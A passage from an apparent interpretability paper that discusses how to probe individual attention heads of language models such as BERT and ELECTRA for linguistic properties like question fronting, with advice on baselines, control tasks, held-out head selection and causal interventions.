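Here $o_{h,t}$ is the output of head $h$ and $W_h$ is a learned matrix. Later layers receive only this sum, added to the vector that entered the layer, so they have no separate record of each head's contribution. Two heads could each contribute half of a feature. They could also cancel out. If one head adds a direction that represents "how" and another subtracts it, a probe would find the question word in both heads, but none of it would reach the next layer. Separator joins its four codebook vectors end to end instead of adding them, so its decoder can treat each head separately.

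Some results suggest that features are spread across heads. Twelve heads predicted length better than any single layer of BERT, GPT-2 XL's heads were more informative together than alone, and mGPT had no single head for word order. But several heads could also hold different pieces of evidence about a property, or copies of the same noisy evidence, without any superposition. Distinguishing these cases would require showing that a feature is present in a combination of heads but absent from each of them. Some effects do depend heavily on one head, as with word order in Llama 3.

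### What a sound transfer would need

The first step is to choose a property. The wh-word is too easy for an attention head, for the reasons above. Fronting is better, because "What does a moose eat?" and "A moose eats what?" contain the same question word in different positions. A baseline that averages word vectors would show how well the words alone predict fronting. The training and test questions should also not share templates or paraphrase clusters, or the probe could succeed by recognising a familiar type of question.

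The score should be a probe's cross-entropy on new questions, in bits, reported alongside the base-rate entropy. Every head needs the same kind of probe and the same choice of token. Scores from an untrained model and from control tasks with random labels would show how much of the result comes from the architecture and the probe. With clustering, one should fit the centres on one set of questions, count on another, and report results for several values of $K$. The best of the 144 heads in a small BERT will score well partly by luck, so the heads have to be chosen on one set of data and their scores reported on another.

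Probing groups of heads would test whether a single head is the right unit of analysis. If the best head gives 0.5 bits about fronting and the whole layer gives 0.55, that head holds nearly all the information the probe can find. If the layer gives 0.9 bits, much of the information is in other heads or only appears when heads are combined. The probe on the whole layer needs its own control because it has more parameters.

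One also has to intervene on the head before claiming that the model uses it. A suitable experiment would replace the head's output with the one it produces for a question of the other form, as in the word-order study, and compare the effect with that of doing the same to random heads in the same layer. Basile and colleagues used ten random sets for this comparison. The experiment should also include groups of heads, because other heads may compensate for a change in one.

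The result also needs checking in more than one model. Jo and Myaeng found similar heat maps for the small and medium versions of ELECTRA but completely different ones for the large version, although all three were trained on the same task. A careful claim would therefore include the model, the token and the probe. For example, one might claim that a linear probe can extract at least 0.5 bits of information about fronting from the output of one BERT head at the last token.
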